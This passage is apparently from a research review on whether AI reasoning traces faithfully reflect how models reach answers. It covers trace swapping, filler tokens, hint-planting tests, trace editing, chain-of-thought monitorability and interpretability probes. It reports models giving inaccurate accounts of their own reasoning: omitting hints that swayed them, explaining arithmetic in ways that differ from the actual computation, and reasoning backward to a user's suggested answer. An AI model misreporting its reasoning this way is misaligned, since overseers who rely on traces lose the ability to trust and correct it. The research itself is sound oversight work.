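| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
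| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The swapped model scored 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% for the model without traces. Most of the test problems were short, and the model without traces solved every problem of up to four operations. On long problems, both models scored little more than the 15% they would have got by always answering zero. Only correct or partly scrambled traces substantially improved scores on those problems.

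Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results for sums and mazes differ because a longer sum needs more steps in sequence, whereas an unfamiliar maze has a different layout on a grid of the same size. A model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write down an intermediate result, and then the content of the trace matters.

The scrambled traces also show that the validity score tells us little, since a trace that is mostly in order can score zero. None of the traces from these models passed the checker, yet 10% scrambling did not reduce accuracy. It made only the first few sentences unreadable, and those cover early steps that a model can do without writing them down.

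On problems with 23 operations, even the model trained only on correct traces wrote an invalid trace before 750 of its correct answers (31.6%). The checker could not parse 352 of these traces, and another 377 had a step that used the wrong inputs. In 234 of those 377, the wrong quantity or result happened to have the right value, as when the trace adds the number of manatees (21) instead of the number of salivary glands (also 21). In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the effect of the mistake. The derivations in these two groups are invalid, but the answer could still have come from the calculation in the trace.

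The study gives better evidence against inferring foresight from a trace. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on such problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces never contained unnecessary steps. When they trained a model on traces that calculated everything, it calculated nearly everything too. They also tried changing only the question at the end of a problem. In the version with the most irrelevant information, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%, and nearly all of those steps were ones used to answer the original question. Still, about 90% of the correct answers had no unnecessary steps, so habits learned in training can't be the whole explanation.

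The group's other follow-up supports the original result more clearly. Kambhampati and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on incorrect traces did even better at question answering than those fine-tuned on correct ones. Question answering often depends on recalling facts, so it may need fewer written steps than a long calculation.

None of these experiments used a frontier model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the company's unit distance result "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But the published version is a summary that two experts wrote with the help of another OpenAI model, so readers can't tell from it what the original trace was like.

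### Tokens with no meaning at all

A trace might also help just by giving the model more computation. A language model processes every token through all its layers, so even a row of dots between the question and the answer gives it more places to store and combine information. Unlike a real chain of thought, though, the dots don't let the model write down an intermediate result and build on it.

Earlier models benefited from such filler tokens only with special training, but some recent models benefit without it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted filler between the question and the answer and told models to answer immediately. On small systems of equations, the filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. The researchers could also read intermediate values from the models' internal activations at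 the filler positions, so the models were doing relevant work there that a reader could not see in the text.

Extra computation may not explain every such gain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that filler improved results by up to 13 percentage points across 13 models. In one multiplication test, the filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from drawing on the question, so the model can't have been using the filler to work on the problem. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) tested models that read images. Gains from "thought" tokens made of continuous numbers often remained when random values or zeros replaced the tokens, but gains from tokens with a fixed vocabulary did depend on the tokens' content.

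Filler could explain why swapped traces helped the small maze models so much, since an irrelevant trace still gives a model thousands of extra tokens. But in the school mathematics, swapped traces also provided extra tokens and did slightly worse than no trace. The small maze models could also have learned something from the swapped traces during training. Even a search of the wrong maze shows which cells are next to each other, and a model that starts from random weights has to learn that. Training a maze model on rows of dots as long as the A* traces would help to separate these explanations, because the dots would provide the extra tokens without showing which cells are next to each other.

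## The case that written reasoning is still useful evidence

A trace can leave out much of what determined an answer and still give a reader true and useful information about it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, defend this view in their position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its traces. They accept that traces are incomplete, and compare them to the activations at a single layer of a network, which also don't represent the whole computation.

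Kambhampati's group distrusts traces partly because training usually rewards only the final answer. Korbak and colleagues see this as an advantage. Because training shapes only the answer to please readers, the trace may contain information that the answer leaves out.

### Why hard problems need written steps

The main argument is based on the transformer architecture, which nearly all leading language models use. To produce each token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, only from earlier layers to later ones. To feed a late result back into the first layer, the model has to write a token, which then becomes part of its input. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text at some point.

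From this, Korbak and colleagues derive the "externalized reasoning property": on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The claim about working memory follows from the architecture, while the claim about readability is empirical, based on the observation that models learn from human language and tend to use words in the usual way. They admit that a model could give its tokens meanings that nobody can decode, and that important reasoning could happen outside the trace.

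The school-mathematics experiment fits the argument, since correct traces greatly improved accuracy on long sums. The mazes solved with swapped traces don't contradict it, but they show that a model can write a long trace without needing its contents. Whether it needs them depends on both the model and the task. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require a trace as models learn to do more in their activations, and DeepSeek V3's gains from rows of dots suggest that this has already begun.

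On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. That written reasoning can also be informative, but there is no architectural reason to expect it to be.

OpenAI has since adopted much of this position. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says reading traces may be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a way to measure this effectiveness, and OpenAI has added results to the published documentation of its models from o3 to GPT-5.4. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models have little control over the form of their traces.

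### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that hints changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

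*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes both studies and repeats the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". The hint always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that answer after seeing a hint in the text. Young then used two methods to judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and the second used a keyword search followed by a panel of three models for the remaining cases.

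| Model | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. The two methods measure different things. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. For this hint, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%, respectively. A reader of these traces would nearly always have learned that the hint was present, but often not that the answer depended on it.

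DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is also almost twice the figure from 2025, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed. Another weakness is that the design counts every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. A model that was unsure might have switched anyway, in which case the hint had no effect for its trace to report.

Comparing traces with final answers gives better evidence that traces are useful. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users did. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves most things out. Either way, someone who read only the answers would usually have seen no mention of the hint.

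### What a missing hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it does include. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose traces omitted the hint in at least 80% of the relevant cases. Then they measured whether those traces had influenced the answer. With p as the probability of the hinted answer, they compared two effects:

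direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(question, trace written after seeing the hint) − p(question, original trace)

The indirect effect, averaged over many questions, measures how the trace alone changes the model's answer, because the hint has been removed from the question. For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero in all three models. Traces that never mentioned the professor still moved the model towards the professor's answer, so they influenced the answer and were not just added after the decision.

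A trace of this kind contains reasons that affected the answer but doesn't show why the model favoured them. Some traces also state an answer outright, and their effect on the final answer might come from the model copying it.

Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question, and for the small model gemma-3-4b-it, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor approached 90% after 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But that chance can only rise with more attempts, and it would reach 89% after 16 even if each trace had just a 13% chance of mentioning the professor. Most readers see only one trace. Extra attempts also made little difference for two less conspicuous kinds of hint, and the model that judged the traces found only 31% of the mentions that people had marked.

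### Cutting and editing the trace

A more direct approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model then calculated 6% and chose a different answer.

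They also cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. The table gives some of their results. A dependence score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean it changed more often or later in the trace.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with one | Dependence, cut traces | Dependence, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
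| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The algebra and easy science results fit the argument from necessity. The model's answer depended on the trace where the model needed one to do well, and hardly at all where it could answer correctly without it. On LogiQA, however, the trace had a considerable effect on the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can evidently depend on its written reasoning even when it gains little from it.

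Newer models make the test harder to interpret because they correct mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the traces of nine reasoning models, using only problems that all nine had solved. The models usually recovered and reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Some insertions more than tripled the length of the trace, which should not happen if a model ignores its trace. An unchanged answer can therefore come from a model that read the mistake and fixed it.

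Models are less resistant when an inserted sentence states a decision. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. One item in each list, such as Einstein among the scientists, appeared over 99% of the time. After the researchers inserted a reason to avoid that item into the trace, it appeared in only 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason. This shows that text in a trace can determine an answer, though following "I should avoid Einstein" takes no reasoning.

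Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 cited it 35% of the time and Qwen3-8B 14%. The trace was therefore better evidence of what affected an answer than an explanation requested afterwards.

### An editing test for Blocksworld

The same method could test whether a model plans from the state it has written down. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) states the principle that if a model depends on a step, changing that step should predictably change the output. Planning is well suited to this test because a validator can be used to determine exactly which plans the change should produce.

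In the three-block problem from the beginning, C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is A on B and B on C. The model's trace would normally start by describing the starting state. The researcher stops the model after that description, changes "C is on A" to "C is on the table", adds that A is clear to keep the description consistent, and lets the model continue. The prompt still contains the original problem, with C on A.

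Under PlanBench's rules, which *ARBOR* (2026) reprints, "unstack" applies only to a block on another block and "pick up" only to a block on the table. What the plan does with C therefore shows which state the model is using:

| Plan after the edit | Valid from the real start | Valid from the edited start |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Yes | No |
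| Pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | No | Yes |
| Pick up C, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | No | Yes |

If the model drops the unstacking action and gives the four-action plan, the edited sentence has determined the plan, even though that sentence contradicts the prompt. This would be strong evidence that the model uses the state in its trace. It would not show that the trace is complete, or how the model got from that state to those four actions.

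The plan that picks C up and puts it down again would be an intermediate result. The model would have treated C as being on the table but kept the outline of the six-action solution, perhaps from memory.

If the model still unstacks C, the trace may have been irrelevant, or the model may have checked the prompt and trusted it over the trace. The second explanation is quite likely with current models, since a Gemini trace reprinted by Bohnet and colleagues includes a check of the plan against the initial state. If the trace continues with "wait, the problem says C is on A", the model has clearly read the edited line and rejected it. If the model unstacks C without comment, we can't tell from the plan alone whether it overlooked the line, silently corrected it or recalled a textbook solution.

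The test needs at least two controls. One rewords the sentence without changing its meaning, for example to "A is under C". The other changes a fact about a block that is irrelevant to the goal. If either one often changes the plan, the model is reacting to having its text disturbed. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) raise this objection to all such edits in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, because the model would not have written the edited trace itself.

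A three-block problem is also too small to test the argument from necessity, because a good model may solve it without writing anything. A more informative test would use a long problem and change the state recorded in the trace halfway through. The prompt gives only the starting state, so the model would have to replay all the earlier moves to notice the change. If the model relies on the trace as working memory, its remaining actions should follow from the altered state.

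### Asking a question and its reverse

Hints and edits are artificial, and models might behave differently without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary questions in two opposite forms. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, on the grounds that such a comparison between continents is meaningless.

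The study used 4,834 pairs of questions and ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two forms differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on that type of question by at least 5%.
- The form with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on two pairs (0.04%) when it could reason for up to 1,024 tokens.

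The low rates are encouraging, but they don't mean that 99.96% of Claude's traces were faithful. A model that knows where both places are will answer consistently, whatever its trace contains. The test detects only one kind of influence, a strong leaning towards yes or no. The failures don't prove that traces were unfaithful either. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording might affect which facts a model recalls, in which case each trace could accurately record a different calculation. However, they also found signs of the leaning in the model's activations before it had written any reasoning, which supports their interpretation that the leaning influenced the answers.

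### When the cue is in the picture

Balasubramanian and colleagues found in 2025 that multimodal models mention hints in pictures less often than hints in text. This was true even of reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, but reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning still mentioned hints far more often than other models did.

They also found traces that revealed a problem without naming its cause. In one, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. The trace doesn't mention the hint that influenced the answer, but a reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow and has good reason to distrust it.

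In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed models coloured polygons and asked for the colour of one of them, then added marks to the picture that suggested a wrong answer. On 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without marks, it followed the marks 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention them. When the researchers also gave the same wrong suggestion in text, the model followed it 49 times. Its explanation mentioned neither cue in only six of those cases, but in 35 it mentioned only the text. It isn't clear whether the model failed to recognise the marks as a hint or noticed them and left them out.

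The researchers also ran small tests on newer models with both cues present:

| Task | Model | Followed the cues | Followed them without mentioning either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon colours | GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| Polygon colours | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Polygon colours | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 | 0 |
| Recoloured photographs | GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| Recoloured photographs | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 49 | 0 |
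| Art style and visual similarity | GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| Art style and visual similarity | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 of 21 | 4 |

GPT-6 Luna never followed the cues on recoloured photographs, but on art style and similarity it almost always followed them without mentioning them. A single faithfulness score for a model would hide this difference. The samples are small, and the researchers judged only the explanations in the models' responses. Any hidden reasoning might have mentioned the cues more often, as the traces in Young's study did.

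The same study shows how easily an editing test can mislead. On 50 photographs where cues had misled Qwen2.5-VL, the model answered 30 correctly when given the explanation it had written without the cues. It answered 38 correctly when given only its earlier answer, with no reasoning, and one when given the explanation with the answer removed. The improvement in this test came mostly from the stated answer, so edits should change a reasoning step and leave the conclusion for the model to write.

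Some models write traces that contain pictures as well as words. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, report that corrupting the visual parts barely changed accuracy. They attribute this to training that rewarded models for including visual information but not for getting it right. Such a trace would be poor evidence of whether a failed plan came from misreading the picture.

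### Training can change how much a trace reveals

If the usefulness of a trace depends on training, developers can make traces more or less useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as text that the model learns to write to produce a good answer, and that a reader then uses for a different purpose. Training for good answers does not reward the model for preserving details that matter only to the reader.

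One study trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning traces. Another model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on how clear it was and whether it included all the reasoning needed for the answer. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The study then trained the model further, rewarding traces that made its own output more predictable than other traces for the same question did. This recovered 56% of the loss in score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

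The loss was small to begin with. A high rating shows that a trace contains enough reasoning to reach the answer, but not that the model used that reasoning. A trace could also make the output more predictable just because the output appears early in it.

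## What interpretability can show about how a plan is produced

Editing a trace can show that a sentence affected the plan, but not what the model computed between reading that sentence and writing the next action. Interpretability researchers look for that computation in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text.

Suppose a model is about to write the first action of the six-action Blocksworld plan, which is to unstack C from A. There would be good evidence that it already has a plan if a researcher could tell from its activations that it will later stack B on C, and if altering the activations to represent B going on A instead made the model write actions that put B on A. Both findings are necessary, because information about a future action may be present in the activations without influencing what the model does, and a change in behaviour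 may only mean that the alteration damaged the computation.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also require that the network evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds one for yes-or-no questions by recording the activations just before the model starts to reason. It averages them separately for the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no", and takes the difference:

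w = average(yes) − average(no)

If the activations for a new question point in a similar direction to w, the probe predicts "yes". When these predictions are accurate, the activations contained information about the answer before the reasoning began. But the model may not use that information, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes that receive only the original input.

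Bush and colleagues did this with a small network, not a language model, that plays Sokoban on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The network receives the board and chooses one move at a time. It was trained by reinforcement learning and has no built-in simulator or search program. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next step onto it, and another the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either could also predict "never". The box probe scored 0.93 in the middle layer on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives all five outcomes equal weight. A probe given only the contents of the square scored 0.25. That is a weak comparison, because one square contains little information about the rest of the board, but adding the eight surrounding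 squares raised the score only to 0.52.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some examples the network dropped a blocked route for a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had to wait five moves before acting, as one would expect if it were still improving its plan. The evidence that the network evaluates plans comes mostly from examples like the blocked routes, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network forms them.

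### Changing the activations

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long path to the goal. The choice of path was for the player walking to the boxes in some levels, and for one box moving to its target in others. The network normally took the short path. They added the probe's vector for "never" at every square of the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they repeated it with random vectors of similar size.

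| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's direction: probe score | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Player takes the long path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's direction: probe score | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the first square of the long way, so the network had to work out the rest itself. The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any vector that makes the network avoid the short way leaves it only one alternative. Their results varied greatly from one vector to the next. In the table, the box probe scored best in layer 2, but changing the box's route worked best in layer 3, so a better probe score doesn't guarantee a stronger effect on behaviour.

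Results from another set of 200 levels are harder to explain as damage. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target straight away makes the level unsolvable. The network solved none of them unless it had extra time before moving. When the researchers added a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, the network could solve levels without the extra time.

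This is a strong case of planning inside a network, but the method doesn't transfer easily to language models. It relied on the researchers guessing in advance what the network would represent, and on the network storing a separate set of numbers for every square. A language model doesn't store information square by square, and its text can describe the same action in many ways.

### Tracing a circuit

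Circuit tracing requires less guessing. Besides attention, a transformer has components that process the information at each token separately. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for those components in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. The replacement has 30 million "features", many of which are active only for a recognisable concept, such as rabbits or numbers ending in 5. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features contributed to one output token, and through which other features. They then tested what the graph suggested by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

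Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. The same kind of change had no effect at any other token.

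When researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because the replacement model lacks the right features.

The couplet meets both conditions for finding a plan, but the plan covers only one word, about seven words ahead. A Blocksworld plan is harder because each action must leave the blocks in a state that allows the next one.

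The method also showed that Claude's explanation of a calculation didn't match how it had done the calculation. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude combined the outputs of two groups of features. One gave an estimate near 92, and the other gave the sum's last digit, 5, based on the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as people learn to do at school.

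This result is often relevant to explanations but provides little evidence about chains of thought, because Claude gave the explanation after a one-word answer. In another experiment, which examined a chain of thought directly, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed Claude dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which its written reasoning then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. In a similar problem that used the square root of 0.64, which Claude could calculate, it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

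Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it copies the original's attention without explaining it, so the graph can't show why Claude attended to the user's suggestion. Experiments on the original model can confirm that a feature affects the output, but they can't reveal a mechanism that the graph missed.

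### Blocksworld inside a language model

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, represents the rules of Blocksworld. They fine-tuned copies of it on problems with three to five blocks, using a classical planner's plans, random walks, or random walks that never returned to an earlier state. At a random point in a plan, they appended each possible next action in turn and trained probes to tell whether that action was allowed. The probes were almost perfect for every version of the model.

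The researchers also checked whether each model gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one:

| Training plans | Goals reached, 3 to 5 blocks | All allowed actions ranked first | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Plans with only allowed actions, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% | 53% |
| Planner's plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 64% |

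The model trained on a planner's plans solved the small problems perfectly, but it ranked the allowed actions correctly in only 9% of cases, even though a probe could separate allowed from forbidden actions. Emami and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain knowledge that its probabilities don't reflect. Part of this gap may arise because the probe used activations from the tokens of the appended action. The model may distinguish a forbidden action once it appears in the text without having used that information to choose.

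The model trained on random walks ranked actions best but reached none of the goals in six-block problems, although most of its plans for them broke no rules. Its training walks were very short, so it may never have learned to pursue a distant goal. Either way, a model can represent which actions are allowed without having a plan. The probes also had trouble detecting which block was on which, and the researchers did not alter activations to test whether the model used the information the probes found.

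Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied how the reasoning model QwQ-32B handles Mystery Blocksworld. The model solved 35% of the problems, compared with 96% under ordinary names. The researchers made 15 sets of misleading names and averaged the model's activations wherever a given action appeared in its traces. Over the course of the traces, the activations for "pick up" under one set of names became more like those for "pick up" under the others. This levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the point where the model moved from examining single actions to building sequences.

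They then took the average activations for each action from late in successful traces and blended them into the early part of traces for other problems. Doing this in the later layers improved accuracy more than blending in random vectors did, by up to about ten percentage points for some sets of names. Subtracting the learned activations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The model therefore seems to use what it has learned about the disguised actions, but the measured effects are modest.

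Surprisingly, even random vectors helped in the early layers, perhaps because they weakened the ordinary meanings of words such as "attack". The model's scores ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the choice of words, and were lowest when the words formed a coherent story of their own, such as one about planting and harvesting. This supports the earlier suspicion that misleading words cause some of the failures on obfuscated problems.

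QwQ's base model showed nearly the same change in activations when it read QwQ's traces, so the change isn't specific to reasoning models and appears to come from reading a long text about the actions. Reasoning training may add the ability to write such a text. Like Emami and colleagues, Kharlapenko and colleagues studied what the model represents about the actions, not whether it has chosen a sequence of them in advance.

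### When an answer becomes readable

Researchers know more about when reasoning models settle on a single answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished traces: using a probe, cutting the trace off and making the model answer at once, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge from the text whether the model had reached an answer.

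On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, well before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of all three started near chance and rose together. This difference between the two kinds of question was much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues without revealing an answer the model already favours. But a model that recalls a likely answer and then genuinely checks it would produce the same pattern. They also found that passages expressing hesitation, such as "wait", or a sudden realisation occurred almost only in traces where the probe showed a large change in confidence. This is evidence that such passages are more than a habit of style, although they did not consistently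 appear when the confidence changed.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and found that one sentence usually accounted for most of the rise in confidence. Gemma 4 26B reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its trace on average, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They describe the text after that sentence as having "little to no influence" on the answer.

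Their own test suggests this claim is too strong. When they altered half of the numbers after that point in gpt-oss-20b's traces, the answer changed in 28% of cases. When they altered half of the numbers before that point, it changed in 73%, but they also removed all the later text, which might otherwise have helped the model recover.

A probe can also pick up a word the model is about to write, which is easily mistaken for a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several possible answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a similar probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The final answer was unreadable 16 tokens before the model stated its conclusion, but readable 85.7% of the time one token before.

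Han and colleagues found the opposite with another model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Their warning therefore doesn't overturn the results of Boppana and colleagues, but it does suggest a check for any study of planning. A probe that detects "stack B on C" just before the model writes those words may have found only the next phrase, so it should also detect the action much earlier, while the model is writing about other blocks.

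The closest result to finding an internal plan in a reasoning model is about the decision whether to call an external tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could read this decision from the model's activations, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Altering the activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the model then often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. This result meets both conditions, but for a single choice rather than a sequence of actions.

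*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, in models that reason in vectors instead of words, later steps could still affect the result after the correct answer had become readable.

### Which sentences steer the rest

Cutting off a trace shows which sentence completes an answer, but an earlier sentence may have made that one almost inevitable. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore had a model continue the trace 100 times from just before a sentence, and again from just after it. It compared the final answers from the two sets, excluding continuations in the first set that began with a sentence of the same meaning as the original.

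Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more with complete continuations. A calculation can produce the answer even though the decision to do it came earlier. The sentence that Scalena and colleagues identify may likewise be where the model finishes its work rather than where it chose its approach.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. The results agreed with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. The traces came from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten mathematics problems, each of which it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences about strategy may matter less on a Blocksworld problem whose method the model already knows.

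### Long traces, closed models and pictures

Existing methods are hard to apply to a long plan. QwQ-32B wrote about 16,000 tokens per Mystery Blocksworld problem, while a circuit graph explains one token and takes an experienced researcher an hour or two to understand. Studying whole sentences, or averaging activations over many tokens, is more manageable but may hide the step that matters. The model can also store the same information in several places. QwQ-32B remained reasonably accurate even when Kharlapenko and colleagues gave every action the same activations over part of the trace. If a change at one point has no effect, the model may have used a copy from elsewhere.

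The models that plan best are also closed, so only Google can examine the activations of Gemini 3.1 Pro and only OpenAI can examine those of GPT-5. Outsiders can study open models as large as DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 solved far fewer of the competition tasks than Gemini did and may not solve them in the same way. Repeating the resampling experiments on a closed model would require its full trace and a way to restart the model from the middle of that trace, and a summary of the trace provides neither.

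*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that multimodal models solve maze images by turning them into a text grid and then listing paths step by step. This written trace shows where the model places the walls, but not whether the model then reasons from the image, the grid or both.

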